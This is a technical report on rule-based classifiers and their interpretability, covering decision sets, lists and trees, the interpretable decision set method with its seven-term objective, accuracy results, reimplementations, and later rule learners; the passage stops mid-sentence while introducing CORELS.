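# Interpretable decision sets and other simple rule models in studies of human understanding

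## What is a rule-based classifier, and how can its interpretability be tested on people?

A rule-based classifier is a model that sorts cases into classes using if-then rules. It might predict whether a loan applicant will repay, what diagnosis a patient has, or whether a defendant out on bail will miss a court date. An algorithm usually learns the rules from past records, though a person can also write them by hand. Computer scientists have studied such algorithms since the 1970s, and much of their interest comes from the idea that people can read the resulting rules. *Decision Rules*, a textbook chapter, calls rules "probably the most interpretable prediction models", provided that the features make sense to the reader and the rules are short and few.

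*On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations* (2025) calls the interpretability of rule models an "accepted belief", which is a fair description of much of the literature. In *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) point to some methods whose designers offered no test on people, and to others whose user studies compared one method with its rivals but did not try to draw general lessons. Testing the belief requires terms for describing the models and a measurable definition of understanding.

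### The parts of a rule model

A condition, which some papers call a "predicate" or "literal", is a test on one feature, such as "age is at least 50". A rule is one or more conditions joined by "and", plus the class the model predicts when all of them hold. The length of a rule is the number of conditions in it.

The coverage of a rule is the set of cases in a dataset that satisfy all its conditions, whatever their true class. In an example from *Decision Rules*, 100 of 1,000 houses are big and in a good location, so a rule with those two conditions covers 10% of the data. If 85 of those 100 houses have a high value, a rule that predicts "high" is right for 85% of the cases it covers. Adding conditions can make a rule more accurate on the cases it covers, but usually reduces its coverage.

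A single rule rarely covers a whole dataset, so most models combine several. A decision set, or rule set, is an unordered collection of rules that each apply independently. A decision list, or rule list, connects its rules with "else if", and the first rule that holds determines the prediction. Both sets and lists need a default class for cases that satisfy no rule. A decision tree starts from one test, the root, and each answer leads either to another test or to a leaf, which gives the class. Decision lists are the newest of the three forms. Rivest introduced them in *Learning Decision Lists* (1987) and suggested reading them as a general pattern with exceptions, where the exceptions come first.

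### One loan decision in three forms

Suppose that a bank approves applicants who have a high income and no past default on a loan, also approves anyone with high savings, and refuses everybody else. As a decision set, the policy looks like this:

- If income is high and there is no past default, approve.
- If savings are high, approve.
- Default class: refuse.

As a decision list:

- If income is high and there is no past default, approve;
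- else if savings are high, approve;
- else refuse.

And as a decision tree with income at the root:

- Is income high?
  - Yes. Is there a past default?
    - No: approve.
    - Yes. Are savings high? If yes, approve; if no, refuse.
  - No. Are savings high? If yes, approve; if no, refuse.

All three models approve an applicant with a high income, a past default and high savings. A reader of the list starts at the top, checks her income, sees that her default makes the first rule fail, and then checks her savings, which makes three conditions. The path through the tree has the same three. A reader of the set who works down the page also checks three, but he can read the rules in any order, and if he starts with savings he needs to check only one.

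That shortcut works because both rules lead to approval. If one led to refusal, a reader would have to check both, since the same applicant might satisfy both. The cases that satisfy two rules are the overlap of those rules. In *Interpretable Decision Sets*, Lakkaraju, Bach and Leskovec (2016) therefore define how a decision set classifies every case: a case that satisfies exactly one rule gets that rule's class, a case that satisfies none gets the default class, and a case that satisfies more than one gets its class from a tie-breaking function chosen by the designer. Across their datasets, 14% to 22% of cases required the default class or the tie-breaking function, so reading one rule in isolation does not give the prediction for those cases.

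In a list or a tree, the model's builder fixes the order in which conditions are read, and a different order can considerably change how much work the reader has to do. The bank could write its list this way: if savings are high, approve; else if there is a past default, refuse; else if income is high, approve; else refuse. Every applicant gets the same decision as before, but each rule now has a single condition, and the reader needs only one check to find the decision for the applicant above. A tree that starts with savings has the same advantage.

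| Form | Conditions written in the model | Conditions checked for the applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Decision set | 3 | 1 to 3, depending on where the reader starts |
| Decision list, income rule first | 3 | 3 |
| Decision list, savings rule first | 3 | 1 |
| Decision tree, income at the root | 4 | 3 |
| Decision tree, savings at the root | 3 | 1 |

The rules in the rewritten list can mislead when read alone, a drawback that the counts do not capture. Read alone, the second rule, "if there is a past default, refuse", is false for this applicant, who has a past default and gets the loan. The third rule applies only to applicants with a high income, no past default and savings that are not high, though it appears to approve anyone with a high income. Lakkaraju and colleagues' main argument against lists is that a rule far down the chain applies only when none of the rules above it do, so a reader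 has to keep all of them in mind to understand it.

### Equal in expressive power, unequal in size

With no limit on size, each of the three forms can express any function that the others can. To turn a tree into a set of approval rules, one writes down a rule for every path that ends in approval. The income-first tree has three such paths:

- income is high, and there is no past default;
- income is high, there is a past default, and savings are high;
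- income is not high, and savings are high.

That makes seven conditions, whereas the original set had three. Every path starts at the root, so each contains a condition on income. Chiu (2025), in *An Algorithm for Identifying Interpretable Subgroups With Elevated Treatment Effects*, gives this restriction as one reason to prefer rule sets to trees. Two of the three conditions in the middle path are redundant, since high savings alone would have been enough. *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations* cites a 2022 result that there is no limit to how many redundant conditions a tree path can contain.

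The equivalence holds only when length is unlimited. Rivest proved that lists with at most *k* conditions per rule can express every function that a tree of depth *k* or an "or" of rules with at most *k* conditions can express and, when *k* is smaller than the number of features, some functions that neither can. The loan policy is an example with *k* = 1. The rewritten list needs only one condition per rule, but no set of one-condition approval rules could replace it, because a high income is sufficient only with a clean record. A tree for the same policy needs a depth of three. Chiu gives a similar example for sets and trees, in which two rules of three conditions each, with two conditions in common, need a tree of depth four. A limit of, say, three conditions therefore constrains a set, a list and a tree differently, and anyone who compares the "size" of models across forms has to say what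 they are counting.

### Simulatability

Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, complained that papers proclaimed their models interpretable without saying what the word meant, and he separated several meanings. The one that matters most for rule models is simulatability. A model is simulatable if a person can take the input data and the model and, in reasonable time, step through every calculation needed to produce the prediction. (Two other meanings concern whether each part of the model makes sense by itself and whether the training algorithm is well understood.)

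Lipton noted that simulatability might come in two kinds, one based on the total size of the model and the other on the work needed for a single prediction. These can differ greatly for trees. A full tree of depth 10 contains 1,023 tests, but each case passes through only ten. Decision sets and lists have no such shortcut for a case that ends in the default class, because the reader has to find a failed condition in every rule.

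He conceded that "reasonable" is subjective, but thought that the limits of human cognition restrict how much people can disagree about it. He concluded that rule systems, trees and linear models are not intrinsically interpretable, because an unwieldy rule list or a deep tree may be less transparent than a compact neural network.

Simulating one case is also a narrower skill than knowing what a model does in general. A refused applicant wants the reason for one decision, while a regulator may want to know who gets refused. Someone could classify every applicant correctly and still describe the refused group wrongly, because the loan set contains no rule for refusal. To describe that group, a reader has to negate both approval rules and combine the results: savings are not high, and either income is not high or there is a past default.

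### Three levels of evaluation

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) sorts tests of interpretability by how close they are to actual use.

Application-grounded evaluation tests a model with real users doing real tasks. For example, doctors make diagnoses with the model's help, and the experimenter measures whether they catch more errors or discover something new. A shortened version of the task also qualifies if domain experts do it. Doshi-Velez and Kim want such studies to include explanations written by humans as a baseline. Application-grounded evaluation provides the strongest evidence because it tests the system for its intended purpose, but it is also the most expensive kind.

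Human-grounded evaluation still tests people, but on a simplified task. Lay people can participate, so samples can be larger and cost less. The experimenter may show participants two explanations and ask which is better. Participants may also see a model and a case and be asked what the model will predict, which tests what Lipton calls simulatability, or be asked what would have to change in the case for the prediction to change.

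Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no people. The researcher picks a formal property as a proxy for interpretability and shows that a method does well on it. Such proxies remain common. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) caps the depth of its decision trees to ensure they are simulatable. *Towards the Formalization of a Trustworthy AI for Mining Interpretable Models* (2025) bases the complexity of a rule model on the number of rules and the complexity of each one, and Chiu caps the total length of the rules.

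Doshi-Velez and Kim consider this kind of work most appropriate once someone has validated the type of model or the proxy, for instance in experiments with people. They add that it may also be appropriate when a method is not yet mature or when experiments on people would be unethical. A paper reporting that its algorithm learns half as many rules as a competitor has shown something about interpretability only if fewer rules help readers.

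### Why experimenters chose rule models

Most human studies of rule models are at the middle level, which suits rules well. For an applicant with a high income, a past default and low savings, the loan set gives one correct answer, "refuse", and anybody can verify it from the page. Narayanan, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?*, call such tasks intrinsic, because the explanation (here, the rules) and the case contain everything needed to answer. Whether the bank should trust that refusal is an extrinsic question, because the answer depends on how such borrowers behave, and participants will bring different assumptions about that. Narayanan and colleagues grant that people ultimately care about extrinsic tasks, but they started with intrinsic ones because these are far easier to control.

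Knowing the exact rule behind each decision has also been useful outside human studies. *Pando* (2026), which tests interpretability methods for language models, generates its decision problems from random decision trees of depth one to four, so the experimenters know which features should matter.

Rules are also easy to write by hand. Narayanan and colleagues wrote their own decision sets to resemble what an algorithm might produce, which gave them control over every line. But a handwritten set may be tidier than one learned from real records, so applying results from handwritten sets to learned models requires some caution.

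The third attraction is that a writer of rules can change one property and leave the others alone. Adding "if a guarantor signs, approve" to the loan set increases the number of rules without lengthening the existing ones. Adding "and the applicant has held a job for two years" to the savings rule instead makes that rule longer but leaves the number of rules at two. Replacing that job condition with "and income is high" changes neither count, but income now appears in both rules. Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, give this range of adjustable properties as one of their reasons for studying decision sets, along with the many existing algorithms for learning them. Those algorithms can penalise different kinds of complexity, and their designers need to know which penalty is worth a possible loss of accuracy. Experiments can inform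 choices that are not obvious, such as whether a designer with ten rules of four conditions should cut the rules or the conditions.

The experiments address two questions. The first is which form people understand best, since sets, lists and trees can express the same decisions. Lakkaraju and colleagues argue for sets because each rule can stand alone, but the loan example shows that a reader can sometimes reach the answer in a single step with a well-ordered list or tree. The second is whether length, in rules or in conditions, predicts understanding, as designers have mostly assumed. The earlier studies that Lage and colleagues review had conflicting results. One found that longer models were harder to simulate, while others found that larger models can be more interpretable. It was unclear whether the conflict came from differences in the models, the tasks, the domains or the definitions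 of "interpretable".

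## What is an interpretable decision set, and how is one learned?

Many earlier rule-learning methods optimized only for accuracy and depended on the rule format to make the result readable. Lakkaraju and colleagues made readability part of the learning goal. Their method, interpretable decision sets (IDS), first mines a pool of candidate rules from the training data, then searches the pool for a subset that scores well on a formula combining accuracy with simplicity.

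### Rules, default class and ties

Formally, the conditions of a rule are together called an itemset. A decision set is any collection of itemsets, each paired with a class. The designer adds a default class and a tie-breaking function.

In their experiments, Lakkaraju and colleagues used the most common class in the training data as the default and broke ties in favour of the rule with the highest F1 score on that data. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of a rule's precision (the share of the cases it covers that belong to its class) and its recall (the share of that class that it covers). A fraud detector might instead default to the rarest class to miss fewer frauds, and a majority vote among the rules could settle ties.

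Lakkaraju and colleagues describe the default class and the tie-breaker as rarely needed, but 14% to 22% of cases required one or the other. The default class adds only one line to the model, but breaking ties by F1 score requires ranking the rules, which puts them in an order. Filip and Kliegr (2019), in *PyIDS*, their reimplementation of the method, sort the rules by F1 score and give each case the class of the first rule that holds, as a decision list does. Zhang and Gionis (2020), in *Diverse Rule Sets*, also count a model as a decision list if it ranks individual rules. A decision set with this tie-breaker therefore differs from a list only if its rules seldom overlap.

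The example in the 2016 paper contains such an overlap. One rule predicts lung cancer for smokers aged 50 or over who have a respiratory illness. Another predicts diabetes for smokers aged 60 or over whose body mass index is at least 0.2 on the dataset's scale. A 65-year-old smoker with a respiratory illness and an index of 0.3 satisfies both rules, and a reader can't tell from the page which diagnosis the model will give.

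### The case against "else"

To show how a rule in a list depends on the rules above it, Lakkaraju and colleagues print a list learned from the same medical records. Its third rule predicts diabetes if body mass index is at least 0.2 and age is at least 60. Written out in full, that rule covers patients who

- do not combine a respiratory illness with smoking and an age of at least 50,
- are not at risk of depression,
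- have a body mass index of at least 0.2, and
- are at least 60 years old.

The full version has six conditions, four of them inside negations.

They also object that each new rule in a list can apply only to cases the earlier rules left over, so the rules describe narrower and narrower groups. They add that when there are many classes, most first appear far down the list, where the reader meets them only as alternatives to the classes above. This doesn't suit a specialist in a rare disease, who wants a rule for that disease that makes sense by itself. On the medical data, the competing list learner produced no rule for two rare blood cancers.

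These objections concern the meaning of a single rule or class. They matter less when the task is to find the prediction for a single case, as in the loan example. Students did better with sets than with lists in the same paper's user study, where most of the questions were about classes and rules.

### The seven terms of the objective

The learning method looks for the decision set R with the highest value of

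λ₁f₁(R) + λ₂f₂(R) + … + λ₇f₇(R),

where each f is a score for one desirable property and each λ is a weight of zero or more. In the table, N is the number of training cases, K the number of candidate itemsets, and L the largest number of conditions in any candidate. Each overlap is a number of training cases.

| Term | Formula | What it rewards |
|---|---|---|
| f₁, size | K − number of rules | Few rules |
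| f₂, length | L × K − total number of conditions in all rules | Few conditions |
| f₃, same-class overlap | N × K² − sum of the overlaps between rules that predict the same class | Separate rules within a class |
| f₄, cross-class overlap | N × K² − sum of the overlaps between rules that predict different classes | Separate rules across classes |
| f₅, classes | Number of classes that at least one rule predicts | A rule for every class |
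| f₆, precision | N × K − sum, over all rules, of the cases each covers wrongly | Few wrongly covered cases |
| f₇, recall | Number of cases that at least one rule covers correctly | Many correctly covered cases |

The two overlap terms are separate so that a designer can weight them differently. For example, a designer might penalise overlap between rules for different classes more heavily than overlap between rules for the same class, such as the two approval rules in the loan example.

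Two rules that share no training cases may still both apply to a new case. In work that uses logical solvers to find the smallest possible decision set, such as *A Scalable Two Stage Approach to Computing Optimal Decision Sets* (2021), two rules overlap if any possible combination of feature values satisfies both. Zhang and Gionis point out that, in theory, rules built from yes-or-no features always overlap by this definition, because a case with every feature present would satisfy all of them.

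The constants in the formulas, such as K in the size term, turn penalties into rewards. Fewer rules are better, so the method subtracts the number of rules from K and maximises the difference. The constants are meant to keep the objective from falling below zero, as the search algorithm's guarantee requires. K is not a strict upper bound on the number of rules, because each itemset can appear once with every class. A selection could therefore contain more than K rules and have a negative size term, but this hardly matters for models small enough to read. *How do I fool you?* (2019), a paper on misleading explanations of opaque models, uses constants in the same way in a later objective for decision sets.

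A small example, invented for this report, shows how the terms add up. It has ten cases, two classes and three candidate itemsets of at most two conditions each, and every weight is 1. Rule A has one condition and covers cases 1 to 5, but misclassifies case 5. Rule B has two conditions, predicts the other class and covers cases 5 to 8, all correctly.

| Term | Rules A and B | No rules | Upper limit |
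|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 3 − 2 = 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Length | 6 − 3 = 3 | 6 | 6 |
| Same-class overlap | 90 − 0 = 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Cross-class overlap | 90 − 1 = 89 | 90 | 90 |
| Classes | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Precision | 30 − 1 = 29 | 30 | 30 |
| Recall | 8 | 0 | 10 |
| **Total** | **222** | **219** | **231** |

A model that correctly covers eight of ten cases scores only three points higher than a model with no rules. Its rules gain ten points for recall and classes but lose seven on the other terms. With equal weights, adding one condition lowers the score by as much as correctly covering one more case raises it. That balance would be strange for a dataset of 100,000 cases, so the weights matter a great deal.

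This calculation counts only pairs of distinct rules. The sums printed in the paper also pair each rule with itself. That would add the nine cases that A and B cover to the same-class overlap and reduce their total to 213, below the score for no rules. With equal weights, any set of rules would score below having no rules, whatever the dataset, because a rule that covers *m* cases would lose *m* points for overlapping with itself and at least two for size and length, and gain at most *m* + 1 for recall and classes. The notation is probably a slip, because the paper's separate measure of average overlap divides by the number of distinct pairs.

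### Candidate rules

Even a few dozen features produce far too many possible itemsets to consider them all. Lakkaraju and colleagues therefore consider only itemsets that occur often, which they find with Apriori, a standard algorithm from 1994. Apriori starts with single conditions and builds longer itemsets from them. Adding a condition can never increase the number of cases an itemset covers, so if "smoker and under 20" is too rare, the algorithm can skip every longer itemset that contains both conditions. The researchers set the threshold at 1% of the dataset, or about 1,500 of the 150,743 patients in their medical data.

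The method then pairs every frequent itemset with every class. Filip and Kliegr contrast this with CBA, an older method that keeps only rules above a minimum precision. Using every pair gives the search more rules to choose from, but the number of candidates grows quickly. With six diseases, 500 itemsets produce 3,000 candidate rules, most of them bad.

Mining by frequency also has drawbacks. Zhang and Gionis object that frequent itemsets tend to capture common knowledge and may not help to separate the classes. Dash, Günlük and Wei (2018), in *Boolean Decision Rules via Column Generation*, add that mining restricts the search yet often still leaves many rules to filter. The 1% threshold also works against the aim of describing rare classes. If a disease affected 0.1% of patients, any candidate rule would still have to cover at least 1% of them, so at least nine out of ten of the patients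 it covered would not have the disease.

### Submodularity and smooth local search

Even a pool of 100 candidate rules has more than 10³⁰ possible selections. Finding the best one is NP-hard, meaning no known algorithm solves every instance exactly in a reasonable time. The objective has a helpful property called submodularity, or diminishing returns. A rule adds at most as much to a selection as it would to any smaller selection contained in it.

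Suppose that the third itemset in the example gives a rule C, which predicts the same class as A and covers cases 3 and 4 correctly. Added to an empty set, C raises the recall term by two. Added to a set that already contains A, it raises recall by nothing, because A covers both cases, and it lowers the same-class overlap term by two. In general, for a selection P contained in a larger selection Q, and a rule r in neither,

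f(P ∪ {r}) − f(P) ≥ f(Q ∪ {r}) − f(Q).

All seven terms satisfy this inequality, so their weighted sum does too. The sum is also non-monotone, meaning that an extra rule can lower the score. An algorithm therefore has to be able to discard rules as well as add them.

Lakkaraju and colleagues use an existing algorithm called smooth local search. It maintains a working set of rules, which starts empty, and repeats the following steps:

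1. Draw random selections from the pool. Each rule in the working set enters a selection with probability 2/3, and every other rule enters with probability 1/3.
2. For each candidate rule, estimate how much higher the average score is with the rule than without it.
3. If a rule outside the working set has a clearly positive effect, add it and go back to step 1. If a rule inside has a clearly negative effect, remove it and go back to step 1.
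4. Stop when no rule qualifies for either change.

The search is "smooth" because it averages over random selections, so a rule has to be useful in many combinations and not just in the current one. "Clearly" means by more than a tiny fraction (2/n², where n is the number of candidate rules) of a rough estimate of the best possible score.

The user runs the algorithm twice. The first run ends by returning another random selection instead of the working set, with the same probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3, and the second returns all the rules outside the working set. The user keeps the higher-scoring result, whose expected score is at least 2/5 of the best possible score, minus an amount that becomes negligible as the pool grows.

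This last step fits poorly with the goal of a short model. If each of 300 candidate rules is selected with a probability of at least 1/3, the model will contain at least 100 rules on average. A model of 12 rules, the size reported for the medical data, is likely only if the pool of candidates is small or the working set contains nearly all of it. Because the draw is random, Filip and Kliegr found that successive runs could return quite different sets of rules, which made the weights harder to tune. Both their program and the original code therefore also offer a deterministic local search.

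Lakkaraju and colleagues call smooth local search the best known algorithm for such objectives. Zhang and Gionis cite a 2015 result that guarantees half of the best score with a randomised algorithm and a third with a deterministic one.

### What the 2/5 guarantee rules out

In the invented example, no selection can score more than 231, and 2/5 of that is 92.4. The model with no rules scores 219, about 95% of the upper limit, so it would easily satisfy the guarantee, and would also satisfy a guarantee of one half.

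This is because the objective's constants supply 219 of the 222 points that rules A and B receive, and an empty set receives those 219 points too. If the objective counted only the improvement over an empty set, A and B would score three and the empty set would score zero, which is less than 2/5 of the best score. But the theorem would no longer apply, because it requires nonnegative scores and a set of bad rules would score below zero.

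With different weights, always returning no rules can fail to meet the guarantee. If the recall term has a weight of 100 and the others stay at 1, A and B score 1,014 and the empty set still scores 219. The best selection then scores at least 1,014, so an algorithm that meets the guarantee must score at least 405.6 on average.

On larger problems the constants grow faster than the rewards. With 150,743 patients and only 100 candidate itemsets, the constant in each overlap term is about 1.5 billion, while the recall term cannot exceed 150,743. Even with a recall weight of 1,000, the top of the range in which Zhang and Gionis tuned the method, and all other weights set to 1, a model with no rules would reach about 95% of the upper limit. Unless the overlap weights are very small, the guarantee therefore excludes few useless models. The search may do far better than this guaranteed minimum,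 but only tests on data can show whether it does.

### Accuracy on bail, school and medical records

Lakkaraju and colleagues tested the method on three datasets. One has 86,152 defendants released on bail, with four possible outcomes: no problem, a missed court date, a non-violent crime or a violent crime. Another has 21,713 school students, who graduated on time, graduated late or dropped out. The third has 150,743 patients, each with one of six diseases.

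The researchers set aside 5% of the data to choose the weights. They changed one weight at a time, looking for the most accurate model that met several limits. A model could have at most 15 rules, with an average of at most ten conditions per rule. It could leave at most 15% of cases without a rule, the average overlap between two rules could not exceed 10% of cases, and every class needed a rule. The models in the paper are therefore short partly because of these limits, which apply in addition to the objective.

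The measure of accuracy was AUC, the area under the ROC curve, which reflects how well a model ranks cases by their probability of belonging to a class. A score of 50 means the ranking is no better than chance, and 100 means it is perfect. For the decision sets, the probability came from the precision of the rule that decided the case.

| Method | Bail | Students | Medical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretable decision set | 69.78 | 75.12 | 61.19 |
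| Bayesian decision list | 67.18 | 72.54 | 59.18 |
| CBA (rules chosen for accuracy) | 70.68 | 76.02 | 63.03 |
| CN2 (an older rule learner) | 71.02 | 76.36 | 64.78 |
| Decision tree | 70.08 | 75.31 | 63.28 |
| Gradient boosting, 50 trees | 71.23 | 77.18 | 64.21 |
| Random forest, 50 trees | 70.87 | 77.12 | 63.92 |
| Logistic regression | 66.39 | 73.76 | 60.02 |

Decision sets ranked sixth of eight methods on every dataset, ahead of Bayesian decision lists and logistic regression. They trailed the best method by 1.45 points on the bail data, 2.06 on the student data and 3.59 on the medical data. Based on significance tests, Lakkaraju and colleagues consider decision sets comparable to CBA, CN2 and decision trees on the bail and student data, and slightly worse on the medical data.

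None of the methods predicted the diseases well, so the decision set's shortfall on the medical data is larger when measured against chance. The best method, CN2, scored 14.78 points above chance and the decision set scored 11.19 above, about three quarters as much. On the bail and student datasets, the decision set achieved more than 90% of the best method's margin over chance. The paper's abstract describes decision sets as being as accurate as state-of-the-art methods, which is roughly right for those two datasets but overstates the decision set's accuracy on the medical data.

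### Removing terms from the objective

Lakkaraju and colleagues tested what each part of the objective contributes by removing terms and learning new models from the medical data. They removed the size and length terms as a pair, which they called "conciseness", and the two overlap terms as another pair. In the table, overlap is the average share of cases that two rules have in common.

| Objective | AUC | Overlap | Cases without a rule | Conditions per rule | Rules | Classes with a rule |
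|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All terms | 61.19 | 0.09 | 13% | 3.17 | 12 | 6 of 6 |
| No precision | 51.26 | 0.09 | 19% | 3.19 | 12 | 6 of 6 |
| No recall | 53.38 | 0.10 | 14% | 3.18 | 11 | 6 of 6 |
| No overlap terms | 61.02 | 0.16 | 14% | 3.54 | 11 | 6 of 6 |
| No conciseness | 63.64 | 0.04 | 13% | 6.88 | 14 | 6 of 6 |
| No class term | 59.28 | 0.01 | 15% | 3.09 | 10 | 5 of 6 |

On this dataset, removing the conciseness terms raised AUC from 61.19 to 63.64, which is slightly above the figures for CBA and the decision tree and closes roughly two thirds of the gap to CN2. Average rule length more than doubled, from 3.17 to 6.88 conditions, while the number of rules rose only from 12 to 14, so the whole model grew from about 38 conditions to about 96. Whether the shorter rules are worth the lower AUC depends on how much more people understand when rules have three conditions instead of seven,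 which the table doesn't measure.

Longer rules also overlapped less, with the average overlap falling from 0.09 to 0.04. Each extra condition shrinks the group that a rule covers, and smaller groups are less likely to intersect. Two of the properties in the objective therefore conflict, and a designer who asks for shorter rules may have to accept more ties.

Removing the overlap terms raised average overlap to 0.16 but barely changed AUC. Removing the class term left the model without a rule for myelofibrosis, a rare blood cancer.

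The effect of removing the precision term is harder to explain. AUC fell almost to chance, and the share of cases without a rule rose to 19%. Lakkaraju and colleagues attribute the rise to the loss of an incentive to cover cases. But the recall term provides that incentive; the precision term only penalises wrong coverage, so an empty set maximises it. The search or the choice of weights may have contributed. All these comparisons come from a single dataset, so small differences between the rows are weak evidence.

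### Reimplementation and later tests

Lakkaraju and colleagues reported that their method could learn from hundreds of thousands of cases in a few minutes. Filip and Kliegr could not reproduce that speed. The three original datasets are not public, so they looked for open datasets of similar size, but both the code released in 2016 and their own program took too long to run. They compared the two programs on the standard iris dataset instead, which covers 150 flowers.

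On that small problem, PyIDS needed about four seconds to learn from 35 candidate rules, which Filip and Kliegr describe as several orders of magnitude less than the original code. Most of the gain probably comes from storing results. The search evaluates thousands of selections drawn from the same rules, but PyIDS calculates each rule's coverage and each pair's overlap only once. The memory needed to store the overlaps grows with the square of the number of candidates, so large pools remain a problem.

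Filip and Kliegr also found that the original code had no function for applying a learned model to new cases, so they wrote one from the description in the paper. To compare the two programs, they ran the deterministic search in both on data about Titanic passengers, and both selected the same rules. They caution that one match does not prove that the programs always agree. They also report that the seven weighted terms have very different scales and that the original method does not put them on a common scale, so a user cannot tell from a weight how many rules or how much overlap to expect.

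Other researchers found the same limits. *Interpretable and Fair Boolean Rule Sets via Column Generation* (2021) reports that the original code became impractical with more than 1,000 candidate rules. On the datasets small enough to try, its accuracy was mostly not competitive with other rule-set learners, even when the experimenters chose the size and length weights after seeing the test results. Zhang and Gionis could use a few hundred candidates at most and give no results for the method on their two largest datasets, of 7,195 and 16,348 cases. On another dataset, with 2,126 cases, it produced three one-condition rules that predicted no better than chance. Both groups were promoting a rival method, and a method with seven weights gives an unsympathetic tester many ways to get a bad result. Still, both groups tuned the weights, and Filip and Kliegr, who had no competing algorithm, also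 had trouble with the method's speed.

The selected rules also seem less concise than they could be. *QCBA* (2017), a paper on simplifying learned rules, reports that a clean-up step cut average model size by 78% and raised accuracy by 4% in experiments with a faster reimplementation. The experimenters chose settings mainly to make the method run at all, so better weights might have left less to remove.

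The most serious finding is that the learned rules can leave most cases uncovered. Antony, Sankaran and colleagues (2026), in *Learning High Coverage Discriminative Parsimonious Rulesets*, ran the original code on 12 datasets, taking candidate rules from an ensemble of decision trees instead of from Apriori. Average accuracy was 82%, but the rules covered only 35% of test cases on average, and the default class decided the rest. Coverage ranged from 89% on a dementia dataset to 6% on Adult, a dataset of 32,561 people. In the 2016 experiments, by contrast, the medical model's rules covered 87% of cases.

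The tuning may explain part of the difference. Lakkaraju and colleagues rejected any weights that left more than 15% of cases uncovered, whereas Antony and colleagues picked weights between 1 and 500. The objective itself doesn't limit the share of uncovered cases, and the invented example shows how little it can gain from covering more of them. On Adult, the model had nine rules of at most four conditions and was right 81% of the time. It was simple and accurate by the usual measures, but for 94% of the people in the test data, its only explanation was that no rule applied.

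## Which other rule models were proposed as interpretable?

The 2016 decision sets belong to a long line of rule learners, which differ mainly in what they limit, such as the number of rules or conditions, and in how they search for a good model.

| Model | Form | What it limits | How it searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| CN2 (1989), RIPPER (1995) | List or set | Size, only by stopping early or pruning | Learns one rule at a time |
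| Bayesian rule lists (2015) | List | Expected number of rules, and of conditions per rule | Random changes to a list |
| CORELS (2017) | List | Number of rules | Full search that skips hopeless lists |
| Bayesian rule sets (2017) | Set | Number of conditions | Random changes to a set |
| Multi-value rule sets (2017) | Set | Rules, values per rule, and features | Random changes to a set |
| Column generation (2018) | Set | Total complexity | Integer programming |
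| MLIC (2018) | "And" of "or" clauses, or a set | Number of conditions | Logical solver |
| MOSS (2025) | Weighted rules | Number of rules, and their instability | Integer programming |
| CDPR (2026) | Set | Rules, conditions per rule, and overlap | Picks the widest rule first |
| TT-Sparse (2026) | Weighted rules | Features per rule | Neural-network training |

### CN2 and RIPPER

CN2 and RIPPER use sequential covering. They find a rule that fits some of the training cases well, remove the cases it covers, and look for the next rule among the rest. On loan records, they might find the savings rule first, set aside everyone with high savings, and then find the income rule among the remaining people.

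The method is fast but greedy, picking each rule without regard to the rules that will follow. Antony and colleagues add that sequential covering often produces too many rules to read. Malioutov and Meel (2018), in *MLIC*, similarly criticize early list and tree learners for controlling size through early stopping or ad hoc pruning, without a formula that weighed size against accuracy. Most of the later models start from such a formula.

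### Bayesian rule lists

Letham, Rudin and colleagues (2015), in *Interpretable classifiers using rules and Bayesian analysis*, search over whole lists. They first mine frequent itemsets, then give every possible list a prior probability, its plausibility before anyone looks at the outcomes. A list's posterior probability is proportional to its prior multiplied by a measure of how well the list fits the data.

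The prior controls size through two settings, λ and η. The probability that a list has *m* rules is proportional to

λᵐ / m!

and the probability that a rule has *c* conditions is proportional to

ηᶜ / c!.

These are Poisson distributions, truncated to the sizes that the mined itemsets can supply. The user sets λ to roughly the expected number of rules and η to the expected number of conditions per rule. With λ = 3, lengths of two and three rules are equally probable, and a length of six is less than a quarter as probable as either. With η = 1 and a maximum of two conditions, a rule has one condition with probability 2/3 and two with probability 1/3.

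With λ = 3, this part of the prior makes a list of three rules more probable than an empty list, so it doesn't always favor shorter lists. But the prior also divides probability evenly among itemsets of the same length. With thousands of itemsets, any particular long list has a far lower prior probability than any particular short one, and the most probable single list may be much shorter than a typical one. To avoid this, Letham and colleagues estimate the average list length over the posterior distribution and choose the most probable list of about that length.

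They explore the lists with Markov chain Monte Carlo. The algorithm repeatedly moves, adds or removes a rule at random, and accepts or rejects each change so that probable lists turn up more often. On a dataset of finished tic-tac-toe boards, it recovered all eight ways to win and classified every board correctly, whereas two greedy tree learners reached 90% and 94%. But the researchers had set λ to 8, the number of winning lines, and η to 3, the number of squares in each line.

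Their main application was to predict strokes among 12,586 patients with atrial fibrillation, 14% of whom had a stroke within a year. One of the learned lists gives these risks:

- If one side of the body is paralysed and age is over 60: 58.9%;
- else if there is a cerebrovascular disorder: 47.8%;
- else if there was a transient ischaemic attack (a "mini-stroke"): 23.8%;
- else if a carotid artery is narrowed or blocked, without infarction: 15.8%;
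- else if there was an altered state of consciousness and age is over 60: 16.0%;
- else if age is at most 70: 4.6%;
- else: 8.7%.

Lists like this one had an average AUC of 75.6, against 72.1 for CHADS₂, a score that doctors calculate by adding points for five risk factors. Random forests reached 77.4. Averaging the predictions of all the sampled lists raised the AUC by about two points, to 77.5, but Letham and colleagues concede that the average is no longer interpretable.

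"Interpretable Classifiers Using Rules and Bayesian Analysis" describes its rule list as being as interpretable as the CHADS₂ stroke risk score, on the grounds that the two are similarly complex. But a doctor uses CHADS₂ by adding points and uses the list by ruling out one line after another. The paper compared the two only on predictive performance and did not test whether doctors find them equally easy to use.

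### Falling and certifiably optimal rule lists

The risk in the stroke list rises twice on the way down, from 15.8% to 16.0% and from 4.6% to 8.7%. Falling rule lists, which Wang and Rudin introduced in 2015, prevent this by requiring the probability to decrease from each rule to the next. The highest-risk groups are therefore at the top, and everyone further down has a lower risk. The requirement restricts the order of the rules but not their number. Reordering the last two lines of the stroke list would remove one of the two violations without changing any prediction, if they read "else if age is over 70: 8.7%; else: 4.6%".

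Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, raised a different problem. Earlier methods gave no way of telling whether a learned list was the best possible, or how far it was from the best. Their algorithm, CORELS, finds the list with the lowest value of

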